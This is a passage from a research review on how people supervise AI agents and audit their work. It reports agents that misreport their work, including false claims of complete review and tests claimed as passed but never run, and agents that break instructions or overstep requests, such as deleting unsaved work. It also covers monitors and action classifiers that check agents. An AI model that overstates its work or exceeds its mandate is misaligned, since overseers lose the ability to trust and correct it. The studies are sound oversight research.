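Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied websites that try to mislead both the agent and its supervisor, whereas in the timing experiment the mistakes came from the agent. Dark patterns are interface designs that manipulate people's choices, such as a box already ticked to share their data. They built 16 websites with one such design on each. Twenty-two people each did the tasks on eight of the sites themselves and supervised OpenAI's browser agent Operator on the other eight. They watched recordings of the agent, which they could pause, and skipped a task if they disagreed with what it was doing.

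Tang and colleagues found that, on average across 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising an AI agent. They write that supervision helped in 14 of 16 tasks, but their figures show better results for 10 designs, no change for 4 and worse results for 2. Only about 11 people saw each design in each condition, so one person's choice could change a design's rate by about 9 percentage points.

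The improvement may owe more to the agent than to its supervisors. In an earlier test without supervisors, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 designs by itself and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. Those five had the lowest avoidance rates under supervision:

| Design | Working alone | Supervising the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Harmful default setting | 33.3% | 80.0% |
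| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

If Operator behaved the same way in the recordings, it referred the difficult cases to people, who then often let the manipulation through. Pausing still did more good than harm on four of the five manipulations, compared with people working alone. It did not help with unnecessary registration, perhaps because people are so used to creating accounts. One participant who worked alone accepted it, reasoning that some websites require a login to post.

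Supervisors were also less aware of the website's manipulation. When asked whether they had noticed any, they answered "no" 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone. They often avoided a trap without identifying it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions.

Tang and colleagues attribute the lower awareness partly to attentional tunnelling, in which people look only at the path the agent has taken. Several participants examined the product the agent had picked and overlooked the alternatives. One accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the website and decided they might be too small. The screen made this worse by showing the agent's written plan beside its live actions. Eight people described switching between the two and often missing actions, and thirteen said they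 had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

Participants almost always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it, for example before placing an order. By then, the agent had chosen the product, and participants had not seen the products it passed over. Some wanted the agent to involve them sooner. One suggested that it present its top three options and let the user choose.

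## Experiments on reviewing an agent's record and finished work

Auditing an agent's work afterward avoids the time pressure of supervising it while it runs, but it works only if people find the errors. Researchers have tested how well people find errors in a trace or a finished piece of work, and how closely agents' reports match what the agents did.

### Errors in an ordinary trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies from Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Participants used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

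In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once. They asked the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out what a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Although participants could correct the agent and try again, they ended up with a wrong result in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

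The errors were small. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items, although the basket held only two. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

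Participants also found the trace wordy, repetitive, and hard to pick up again after doing something else. This is a serious drawback because most of them wanted an agent so that they could leave it running and come back later.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

Grunde-McLaughlin's group then tried three shorter presentations. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation design gave a short written justification, with phrases that linked to the relevant screenshots. The specification design listed the requirements for a correct answer, ticked the ones the agent had met, and set out the agent's assumptions. Twelve people, eight of them from the earlier study, judged whether finished answers were correct. They could still open the full trace.

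| Design | Wrong answers judged properly, out of 23 | Correct answers judged properly, out of 12 | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 | 11 | 391 s |
| Citation | 12 | 10 | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 | 12 | 525 s |

The specification did best but took over two minutes longer. Each design had its own questions, which may explain some of the difference, and a dozen people are too few to establish a ranking.

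People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and one wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. Judging the process has the same weakness as approving a high-level plan. A flowchart of the aquarium task would look equally sensible whether the agent had found the youth price or guessed it.

Supporting evidence had a similar effect. One participant accepted a wrong answer because they could see the kind of information they would have relied on themselves. Others believed they had checked thoroughly even though they had not opened some of the screenshots.

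Reviewers still need to see the process, because participants also caught errors by noticing that a necessary step was missing. With the specification, some felt lost without the surrounding steps. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation design.

### A faster interface that caught no more errors

The final interface combined these ideas. It listed requirements and assumptions, linked each to highlighted passages in the trace, and marked every requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

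People who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace, a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.65). Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18). But when people missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the ordinary trace (g = 0.85).

We can infer from the published averages that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from correct answers, two of which people had rejected with the ordinary trace. The new interface therefore helped people find the same number of errors faster, and made them more confident when they found none.

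The estimates are very uncertain because there were so few participants. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the interface could have moderately reduced accuracy or greatly improved it. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life.

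The column of green ticks may be one reason for the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. Software that built the list from the trace could easily make the same mistake.

### Code that passes its checks

Finished work is harder to mark as right or wrong than an answer to a factual question, because it can look right and pass every available test while still containing an error, called a silent defect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted silent defects in code that an agent wrote for 36 programmers.

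Each programmer completed six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In every round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a silent defect, and one with a visible failure, meaning that it failed the automatic checks and a comment pointed to the problem. The experimenters warned all the programmers that the checks covered only basic functionality. The programmers could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

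They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Dissanayake and colleagues use these results to distinguish three kinds of oversight that people often confuse. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the work. *Behavioural oversight* is what they observably do to evaluate it, such as rereading the requirements or running a test. *Effective oversight* is whether they found and fixed the defect. A questionnaire can measure perceived oversight and an activity log can measure behavioural oversight, but a person can score well on both and still hand over broken code.

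In one task, for example, the agent had to write a function that added up a gym member's approved charges, subtracted refunds and ignored cancelled charges. The defective version also ignored refunds. A test with an approved $50 charge and a $50 refund for the same member would reveal the defect, because the code would return $50 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal it, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge, which the code handled correctly.

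The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. In most of the misses, they did no extra checking or checked in a generic way, for example by asking the agent to "check" its code. In five cases, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant. Most participants therefore needed to know what to check for, and telling them to check more would have done little, since nearly all were checking already.

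More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects (17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers), although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results fit the experiments on expertise in medicine and aviation, which suggested that knowing the subject helps people judge evidence once they look at it. Frequent use of agents does not teach someone where a refund calculation is likely to go wrong.

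### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Several participants said that an obvious failure had made them more suspicious. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between.

This suggests that a single success can undo the effect of a failure, which would be a problem for people supervising agents that succeed hundreds of times in a row. But the 11 tasks came from only six people. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty: nine of 12 people caught the refund defect, while only one of 12 caught a defect in a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that variation. Overall, though, participants resolved roughly 40% of silent defects whether these came before or after the visible failure in a round.

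Participants also improved between rounds, from resolving 28% of silent defects to 51%, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, but their confidence barely changed. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the later round, but their checks exposed the defect more often and they recognised it more often. Practice may account for some of the improvement. One participant said that the earlier results had made them suspect a trap, which was reasonable because a third of the tasks contained one.

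The experiment probably understates how carefully some people would review real work and overstates it for others. The programs belonged to nobody, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. But defects were far more common than in a good agent's work, and each task was a single function, which a person can read in full in a few minutes.

### Time spent and attention paid

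Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have come after the discovery, because participants who found a defect then had to repair it and test the repair. Across tasks, more time did not reliably mean more defects found. Participants averaged 8.7 minutes on the timetable task, where they nearly always missed the defect, and 6.1 minutes on the refund task, where most of them caught it.

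Dissanayake's group also looked for physical signs of attention, using glasses that recorded participants' gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. In the combined data, people's eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they resolved a defect than when they missed one, but this pattern reversed among the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed another. The watch's measures did not distinguish resolved defects from missed ones, and the pulse sensor in the glasses was too noisy to use.

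Typing was more informative. On tasks where people resolved the defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, but this can't be confirmed from the log. An employer who judged reviewers by their keystrokes could therefore mistake the most careful ones for idle.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were also somewhat informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 people who resolved one defect and missed another rated their thoroughness nearly one point higher, out of five, on the one they resolved. However, they gave these ratings after finishing, and finding a defect could have made them feel more thorough.

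### What an agent's report leaves out

Most supervisors begin a review with the agent's report rather than the full trace, so what the report omits affects what they think to check.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' reports with their logged actions in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 real sessions between developers and coding agents. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Most of this omission is unavoidable in a summary, since a typical session contained 59 actions and its report made four claims.

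They also found that when an agent kept to its stated plan, its report tended to follow what it had done, but the further it departed from the plan, the more closely the report resembled the plan instead. The comparison used only six broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, so it does not prove that the reports were false. But a report that resembles the plan more than the agent's actions describes the sort of reasonable process that persuaded Grunde-McLaughlin's participants.

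A supervisor needs enough information from a report to know where to look. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,799 questions about failures, risks, decisions and progress in 37 coding tasks. A language model answered the same questions from different records of the work. It got 52% right from the user's instructions and the agent's reports, 74% from everything that appeared in the terminal, and 93% from the full record. Even for 30 repairs that passed hidden tests, reports supported only 57% of answers, compared with 92% for the full record.

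In one task, the agent found that a change to Django, a web framework, could cause a server error for some users who changed their password and then returned on another device. Its progress reports did not explain this. A supervisor who read only those reports would have had no reason to ask about it.

Two people examined a sample and judged that over half of the missing information concerned events that the reports mentioned, but in too little detail to answer the question. Adding the relevant evidence raised the share of correct answers by about 19 percentage points, while adding only a mention of the event did not help. The agents could answer 94% of the questions when asked directly, so a supervisor who knows what to ask can get most of this information from them.

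A model that reads every line would get more from 25,000 characters of terminal output than a person, who would probably skim it. Some of the questions also concerned details that few supervisors need. But the gap between reports and the full record was still 36 points when Xu and colleagues looked only at information that two models classified as relevant to supervision.

### Claims that the record does not support

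Agents' reports on their work can also be wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from SWE-chat and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They also analysed 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after developers challenged them, and found that 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

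The false claims often accompanied real work. One agent merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. The developer found out only because the original request still showed conflicts. Confirming that the tests had passed would not have revealed the mistake. Once a developer challenged a false claim, sorting it out took an average of 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity, not counting the time the developer spent reading and thinking.

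Agents also overstate how much they have read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files that fitted within each model's memory. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. By this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs. They admitted this in 152 of the 774, did not mention it in 213, and falsely claimed a complete review in 409. Agents that made the false claim missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file.

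Agents' final reports appear to be more reliable when they admit incomplete work than when they claim success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build and improve other agents, found nine final reports that the record did not support, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure contradicted the record. The numbers are small, but the result suggests that supervisors should spend most of their checking on reports that claim completion.

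Another model can do some of this checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with the trace, using the patterns they had found. It caught 87% of the unsupported claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. The same underlying model caught only 60% when they just asked it to find unfaithful claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had less success with a smaller model. It accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a person had judged unsupported by the log, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts. In one of the claims the person rejected, an agent reported that all tests had passed, though it had only searched the test files and never run them.

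### Finding choices that nobody disclosed

A report can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out a decision that the supervisor would have wanted to make. The agent that split the hotel receipt, for example, could truthfully report that it had filed both amounts within the limits. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark, AgentMonBench, to test whether a monitoring model can bring such choices to a person's attention. It has three parts, each with 100 examples:

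- *SpecGAP* removes conditions from a task's instructions. The monitor has to notice where the finished code settles a question that the instructions now leave open, such as how to score unanswered questions in a test.
- *SilentSwap* changes the code so that it departs from the instructions but still passes the existing tests. One change replaces a requirement for exact answers with a looser comparison of meaning.
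- *FeedbackTrace* uses real sessions from SWE-chat in which a user later objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting saved data. The monitor sees only what came before the objection.

On FeedbackTrace, eight models read the original record and described the decision, and their descriptions scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1 for agreement with the reference answer. For three of the models, the share of examples in which they cited at least one correct piece of evidence fell from 67% for the shortest third of the records to 42% for the longest third.

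Sun and colleagues improved most of the scores by reorganising the record before the model read it. Their software groups each request with the actions and responses that followed, links related groups, and keeps a reference to the original evidence, but the model still has to decide what matters.

False alarms are a large part of the difficulty. In a separate test, half of the sessions contained a decision worth raising and half did not. With the reorganised record, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the sessions with such a decision and 84% of those without one, so its flags barely distinguished the two groups. GLM-5.3 was more selective, flagging 54% and 16% respectively. If only 50 sessions in 1,000 contained such a decision, GLM-5.3 would flag 27 of them along with 152 others, and a supervisor would read between six and seven alerts, on average, for each one that mattered.

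The researchers also added their method to Codex and ran five research tasks, each once with the method and once without. In one task, the agent had to choose the best setting for a classifier, and nobody had specified what "best" meant. Without the method, Codex chose a setting that raised accuracy from 70% to 80% but cut the share of true cases the classifier found from 100% to 33%. With the method, Codex asked the user which measure mattered more, and the user chose accuracy. These five hand-picked tasks show that a monitor can return a decision to the user, but not how often it would. The benchmark scores only the monitors, so it doesn't test whether people who receive the alerts would make better decisions.

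## Usage records from deployed agents

Companies that run agents record what users click, which settings they choose and when they stop the agent. Unlike in most of the experiments, nobody knows how many errors there were for users to catch.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it had reported earlier. Perhaps people were reading the prompts less carefully, the agent was proposing fewer bad actions, or different people were using it.

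Even careful users would approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions that Codex took inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted a user for approval. A separate model reviewed those 720 and refused 7. Fatigue cannot explain the model's 99% approval rate, but missed violations could explain some of it. In tests on invented cases, the model caught only about 90% of the actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Even if it missed several bad actions for each one it refused, though, the great majority of the 720 would have been fine to approve.

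Suppose 10 in every 1,000 prompts propose something harmful. One user refuses all 10, along with 20 harmless actions they want done differently. Another refuses 30 harmless actions and approves all 10 harmful ones. Both users have a 97% approval rate.

The rate also depends on which actions reach the reviewer. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewing model in Cursor, another coding tool, blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. Many routine commands never reach it, so this figure does not show that Cursor's agent is riskier than Codex or that its reviewer is stricter.

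### Why people reject more plans

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may reject a plan because it is wrong, because they have thought of something to add, or because seeing it written down changed their mind. A request to run some tests gives them much less to disagree with, so the rejection rate alone doesn't show that people examine plans more carefully than commands. Showing that would require knowing how many of each were faulty.

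People may also see planning as their part of the job. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model listed the decisions made in the sessions and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A user who already has an approach in mind can compare the agent's plan with it, but may have no view on a particular shell command.

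The contrast is therefore some evidence that people engage when an agent asks about something they have an opinion on. However, reviewing the plan would not have stopped the agent from splitting the hotel receipt.

### Switching the prompts off

Many users no longer see most permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether these two figures are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule, so the share of users with a rule this broad could be about half or only about a quarter. Permission checks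 were also bypassed entirely from the start in 25% of interactive sessions.

UpGuard (2026), a security company, found broad rules less often than Anthropic did when it examined 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published online. Of these files, 14.5% let any Python program run without a prompt, 22.2% allowed the command that deletes files, and only 1.1% contained a rule forbidding anything. Each file covers one project, whereas Anthropic counted users, who may have many projects. Developers normally keep these files private, so those who published them may not be typical.

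The same habit exists at OpenAI, where Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks off.

Because of these settings, the 97% covers only the people who still see prompts, and only the actions they have not exempted. When an agent runs a harmful Python program under a standing rule, the log contains no approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that in 80 of them, the user had set the agent to act without asking. Sessions that went well produce no such reports, so these cases cannot show how risky the setting is.

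### Harm under manual approval and under the classifier

Anthropic has also compared the harm agents did when users approved actions themselves with the harm they did when its action classifier judged the actions. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

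In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the sessions under the classifier, there was harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how many sessions in each mode its system flagged. If there were equal numbers of manual and classifier sessions, and the system flagged 1,000 manual and 3,000 classifier sessions, the reported rates would mean serious harm in 63 manual sessions and 72 classifier sessions. The classifier would then have the worse record overall. If the system instead flagged a larger share of manual sessions, the classifier's advantage would be larger than the percentages suggest.

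Users also chose their mode, and manual approval was the default at the time, so those who switched to the classifier may have been more experienced or had different work. Some users probably kept manual approval for changes to live systems, as Anthropic advises, and those sessions offer more chances to do serious damage. That would make manual approval look worse than it is. The classifier, however, lets agents work longer without stopping, which gives them more opportunities to cause harm in each session.

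Graders may also treat a user's approval differently depending on how the user gave it. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent sometimes asks the user directly for permission. If the user agrees and the agent then deletes the database rows, a grader could reasonably record that the user explicitly asked for the deletion, which would remove the session from the count. Under manual approval, a user who clicked "allow" for the same deletion might not count as having asked for it.

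The comparison also doesn't isolate human judgement. Under manual approval, standing rules let some commands run without a prompt, so nobody may have reviewed some of the harmful ones. Anthropic suspends the broadest of these rules in classifier mode, so part of the classifier's advantage could come from checking commands that nobody was checking before.

The result agrees with Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, and it comes from real work. It is reasonable evidence that the classifier does better than manual approval as people commonly use it, but much weaker evidence about people who read their prompts. Anthropic has said that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. In August 2026 the company made the classifier the default on several plans, which switched many users to it who had not chosen it. Comparing the same accounts before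 and after that change would remove much of the self-selection.

### Whether experienced users supervise less

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had studied how people's supervision changes as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about 10 times. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

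Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise agents but have not necessarily stopped supervising them. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

The study mentions two other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input from a person. And because Claude Code asked for approval by default, new users started out approving actions whether or not they preferred to supervise that way.

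Longer turns could produce the same pattern. In the 400,000-session study, a prompt from an expert in the task led to about 12 agent actions, compared with 5 for a novice. If the chance of an interruption per action stayed the same, going from 5 actions to 12 would raise interruptions from 5% of turns to nearly 12%, even if users watched no more closely. The study measured subject knowledge rather than time spent using Claude Code, so this calculation only illustrates how large the effect could be.

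Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but 17% of the time they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% of the time because they already had enough help to continue alone.

An independent dataset gives mixed support to Anthropic's reading. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of coding sessions, the latest version of which holds almost 18,000. Claude Code users interrupted 4.5% of turns and objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts. They objected about as often when the agent wrote more than 99% of the code they saved to the project as when they wrote part of it themselves, so people who hand over nearly all the coding still monitor the agent's work to some extent.

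They may still examine the code less. In those sessions, users kept 65% of the agent's code, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that this could reflect better code or less scrutiny. An automatic scan found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the agent-written code and 0.15 in the jointly written code. The projects may have differed, but these findings together are what one would expect if people kept correcting behaviour they could see while reading less of the code.

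The logs support the claim that experienced users supervise differently, but not that they supervise just as well, because nobody measured how many of the agent's errors each group caught. Dissanayake's experiment gives a reason for doubt, since experience with agents made no detectable difference to whether participants found silent defects.

### Harder tasks and longer runs

People are less involved in individual actions when the task is complex. In Anthropic's data from other companies' agents, a person had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. Approving every step of a one-line edit is far easier than approving every step of writing a compiler.

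The agent's own questions may make up for some of this. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. About 35% of its stops offered the user a choice between approaches, a decision a supervisor would want to make. But an agent asks only when it detects its own uncertainty, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments. Baumann and colleagues also found that Claude Code asked questions in only about 3% of its turns, less often than users interrupted it. The two studies covered different users and may have defined questions differently.

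Long runs seem to get the least attention. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* analysed Claude Code records from companies that use Jellyfish's software. A person was active for at most 30% of the time in 9% of the shorter turns and in 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns. This is partly a result of the definition of a turn, which ends when a person gives input, so a turn can only become very long if the person says little. Some of the time was also spent waiting, as when one agent ran for over three hours because an automated build and test process had not finished.

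Delegating large tasks to agents is no longer unusual. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, by May 2026 about a quarter of sampled individual Codex users had made at least one request for work that would take a person an estimated eight hours or more.

### What users have to correct

Besides clicks, conversation logs often include users telling the agent what it did wrong. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such complaints in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, some of them from an earlier release of SWE-chat. A model extracted episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and a second pass discarded nearly half of them as poorly supported. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% of that sample genuine.

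An episode could belong to more than one type:

| What the agent did | All episodes | In a code editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% | 32% | 49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | 20% | 27% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | 23% | 8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or problem | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| Went beyond the request | 10% | 12% | 8% |
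| Ran a malformed command or tool call | 3% | 2% | 4% |

Faulty code accounts for less than a fifth of the episodes. More often, the agent did something that the developer had ruled out or not intended. In one case, a developer asked for a small database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent turned it into a full migration. Testing whether the code works would not necessarily catch this.

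About 90% of the episodes only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust. Another 8% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting work the developer had not yet saved to the project's history. These proportions are approximate, because the model's severity ratings matched the experts' in only 64% of a sample.

The conversation showed a resolution in only 1,504 episodes. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. In 6% the developer took over, and in 3% the agent corrected itself. An episode entered the data only if a developer complained, so an agent that noticed and repaired its own failed command before anyone commented would not appear. The 91% is therefore not the share of all agent mistakes that need a person to intervene. Some of the other 14,614 episodes may also have been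 resolved, since people often move on without confirming that something now works.

Tang and colleagues argue that the damage was small because developers were there to stop it. This is plausible, but we cannot tell from the logs what would have happened if the developers had said nothing. When agents caused damage on the command line, where people tend to delegate broader tasks, they affected something outside the project 8% of the time, compared with 2% in code editors.

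Complaints per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while a growing share of them were about agents breaking instructions or misreporting their work. Agents probably improved, but complaints would also fall if developers checked less and so noticed fewer mistakes, or if they fixed more mistakes by hand without complaining.

### Measuring attention behind the click

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings suggest. The paper recommends collecting evidence beyond the approvals, including how long reviewers take to approve, how often they edit or reject proposals, and the quality of a sample of their reviews.

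In extreme cases, response times can show that a user approved an action without reviewing it. Nobody can read a 40-line script in one second, but a user who takes a minute to approve it may just have been away from the screen. Having a second person re-examine a sample of approvals is more informative, but detecting rare failures requires a large sample. If one approved action in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing none.

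The same paper therefore also suggests planting incorrect proposals among the real ones and blocking them before they take effect, much as Anthropic did with its hired testers. Doing this during ordinary work would show how often people catch bad actions when their own systems are at risk.

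## Interviews, surveys and fieldwork with people who supervise agents

To learn why people approve an agent's actions or stop it, researchers have interviewed people who supervise agents for a living, watched them work and read what they write online. Most of these people are programmers.

### Before, during and after the run

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and all but one used agents at least several times a week.

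Some developers put a lot of work into settings before writing any requests, either listing things the agent must never delete or maintaining a file of standing instructions about the project. Others had never changed the defaults, and one used an agent that another team had set up. The developers then planned the task with the agent and split it into small pieces that they could test separately. When an agent repeatedly misunderstood the task, one developer wrote the core of the code by hand and let the agent do the rest.

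The developers rarely watched the agent work. On production software, they mostly gave it tasks that took a minute or less, so they glanced at the log or ignored it, and looked more closely if a run took unusually long. Correcting an agent partway through was unreliable. One developer found that the agent never got back on track, and that it was better to stop the run, rewrite the request and start again.

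The developers talked most about reviewing finished work. One who worked on part of a larger system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." He did this because colleagues made decisions that relied on his knowing how the code worked. Developers let agents run with few restrictions when the work was a prototype. Reviewing an agent's code was slow because the developers had not written it, and after each correction they had to review it again in case the agent had changed something else.

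### Four shortcuts for reviewing finished work

Few developers could check everything, so they relied on rules of thumb. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes four, each sound only under certain conditions, and presents them as necessary adaptations to the volume of work.

Developers who had worked hard on a plan often checked the plan instead of the work, which assumes that the plan accurately describes what the agent did. One looked only at the plan and the result and did not care what the agent did in between. Relying on the plan is reasonable if it settles the important choices and the agent follows it. If the agent departs from the plan, its report may not reveal this. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further agents strayed from the plan, the more closely their reports resembled it.

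*Passing tests guarantee that the code is correct.* Test results are quicker to read than code, and a failed test shows where to look. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure they captured exactly what the designer wanted. The heuristic fails when the tests leave something out, or when an agent writes both the code and the tests and builds the same misunderstanding into both. For example, if the agent wrongly thinks that cancelled charges count towards a total, its test will expect them to count.

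Skimming an agent's code can catch a missing file or a superfluous function, but not a wrong calculation inside a necessary function. Before submitting code, one developer skimmed the name and inputs of every function and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. Another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change. One developer also checked that the agent's changes matched the reasons it gave, which shows only that the agent's account is consistent.

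Trusting an agent with unfamiliar work is risky because people then rely on it most where they are least able to notice its mistakes. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line, and they "looked legit" to him. This kind of review may be good enough when little is at stake or when someone can check the result without knowing the language.

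Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. The value of this check depends on how often the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose each gets a yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, an answer they agree on is wrong about 1% of the time. If the two agents have half of each agent's mistakes in common, that rises to about 6%.

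### Acceptable results from faulty methods

Fieldwork can show how one of these shortcuts lets a particular error through, though the interviews do not show how often this happens. Passi and Singh observed a team of biologists and computer scientists who test agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. The team runs an agent under fixed conditions and examines its output and logs afterwards.

In the fruit fly case, the agent had to compare how fast flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The laboratory calculates averages for each fly and then averages across the flies. The agent used only one fly, but its figures still passed the numerical check because that fly's speeds happened to be close to the group average. The team found the shortcut only when they reconstructed the run.

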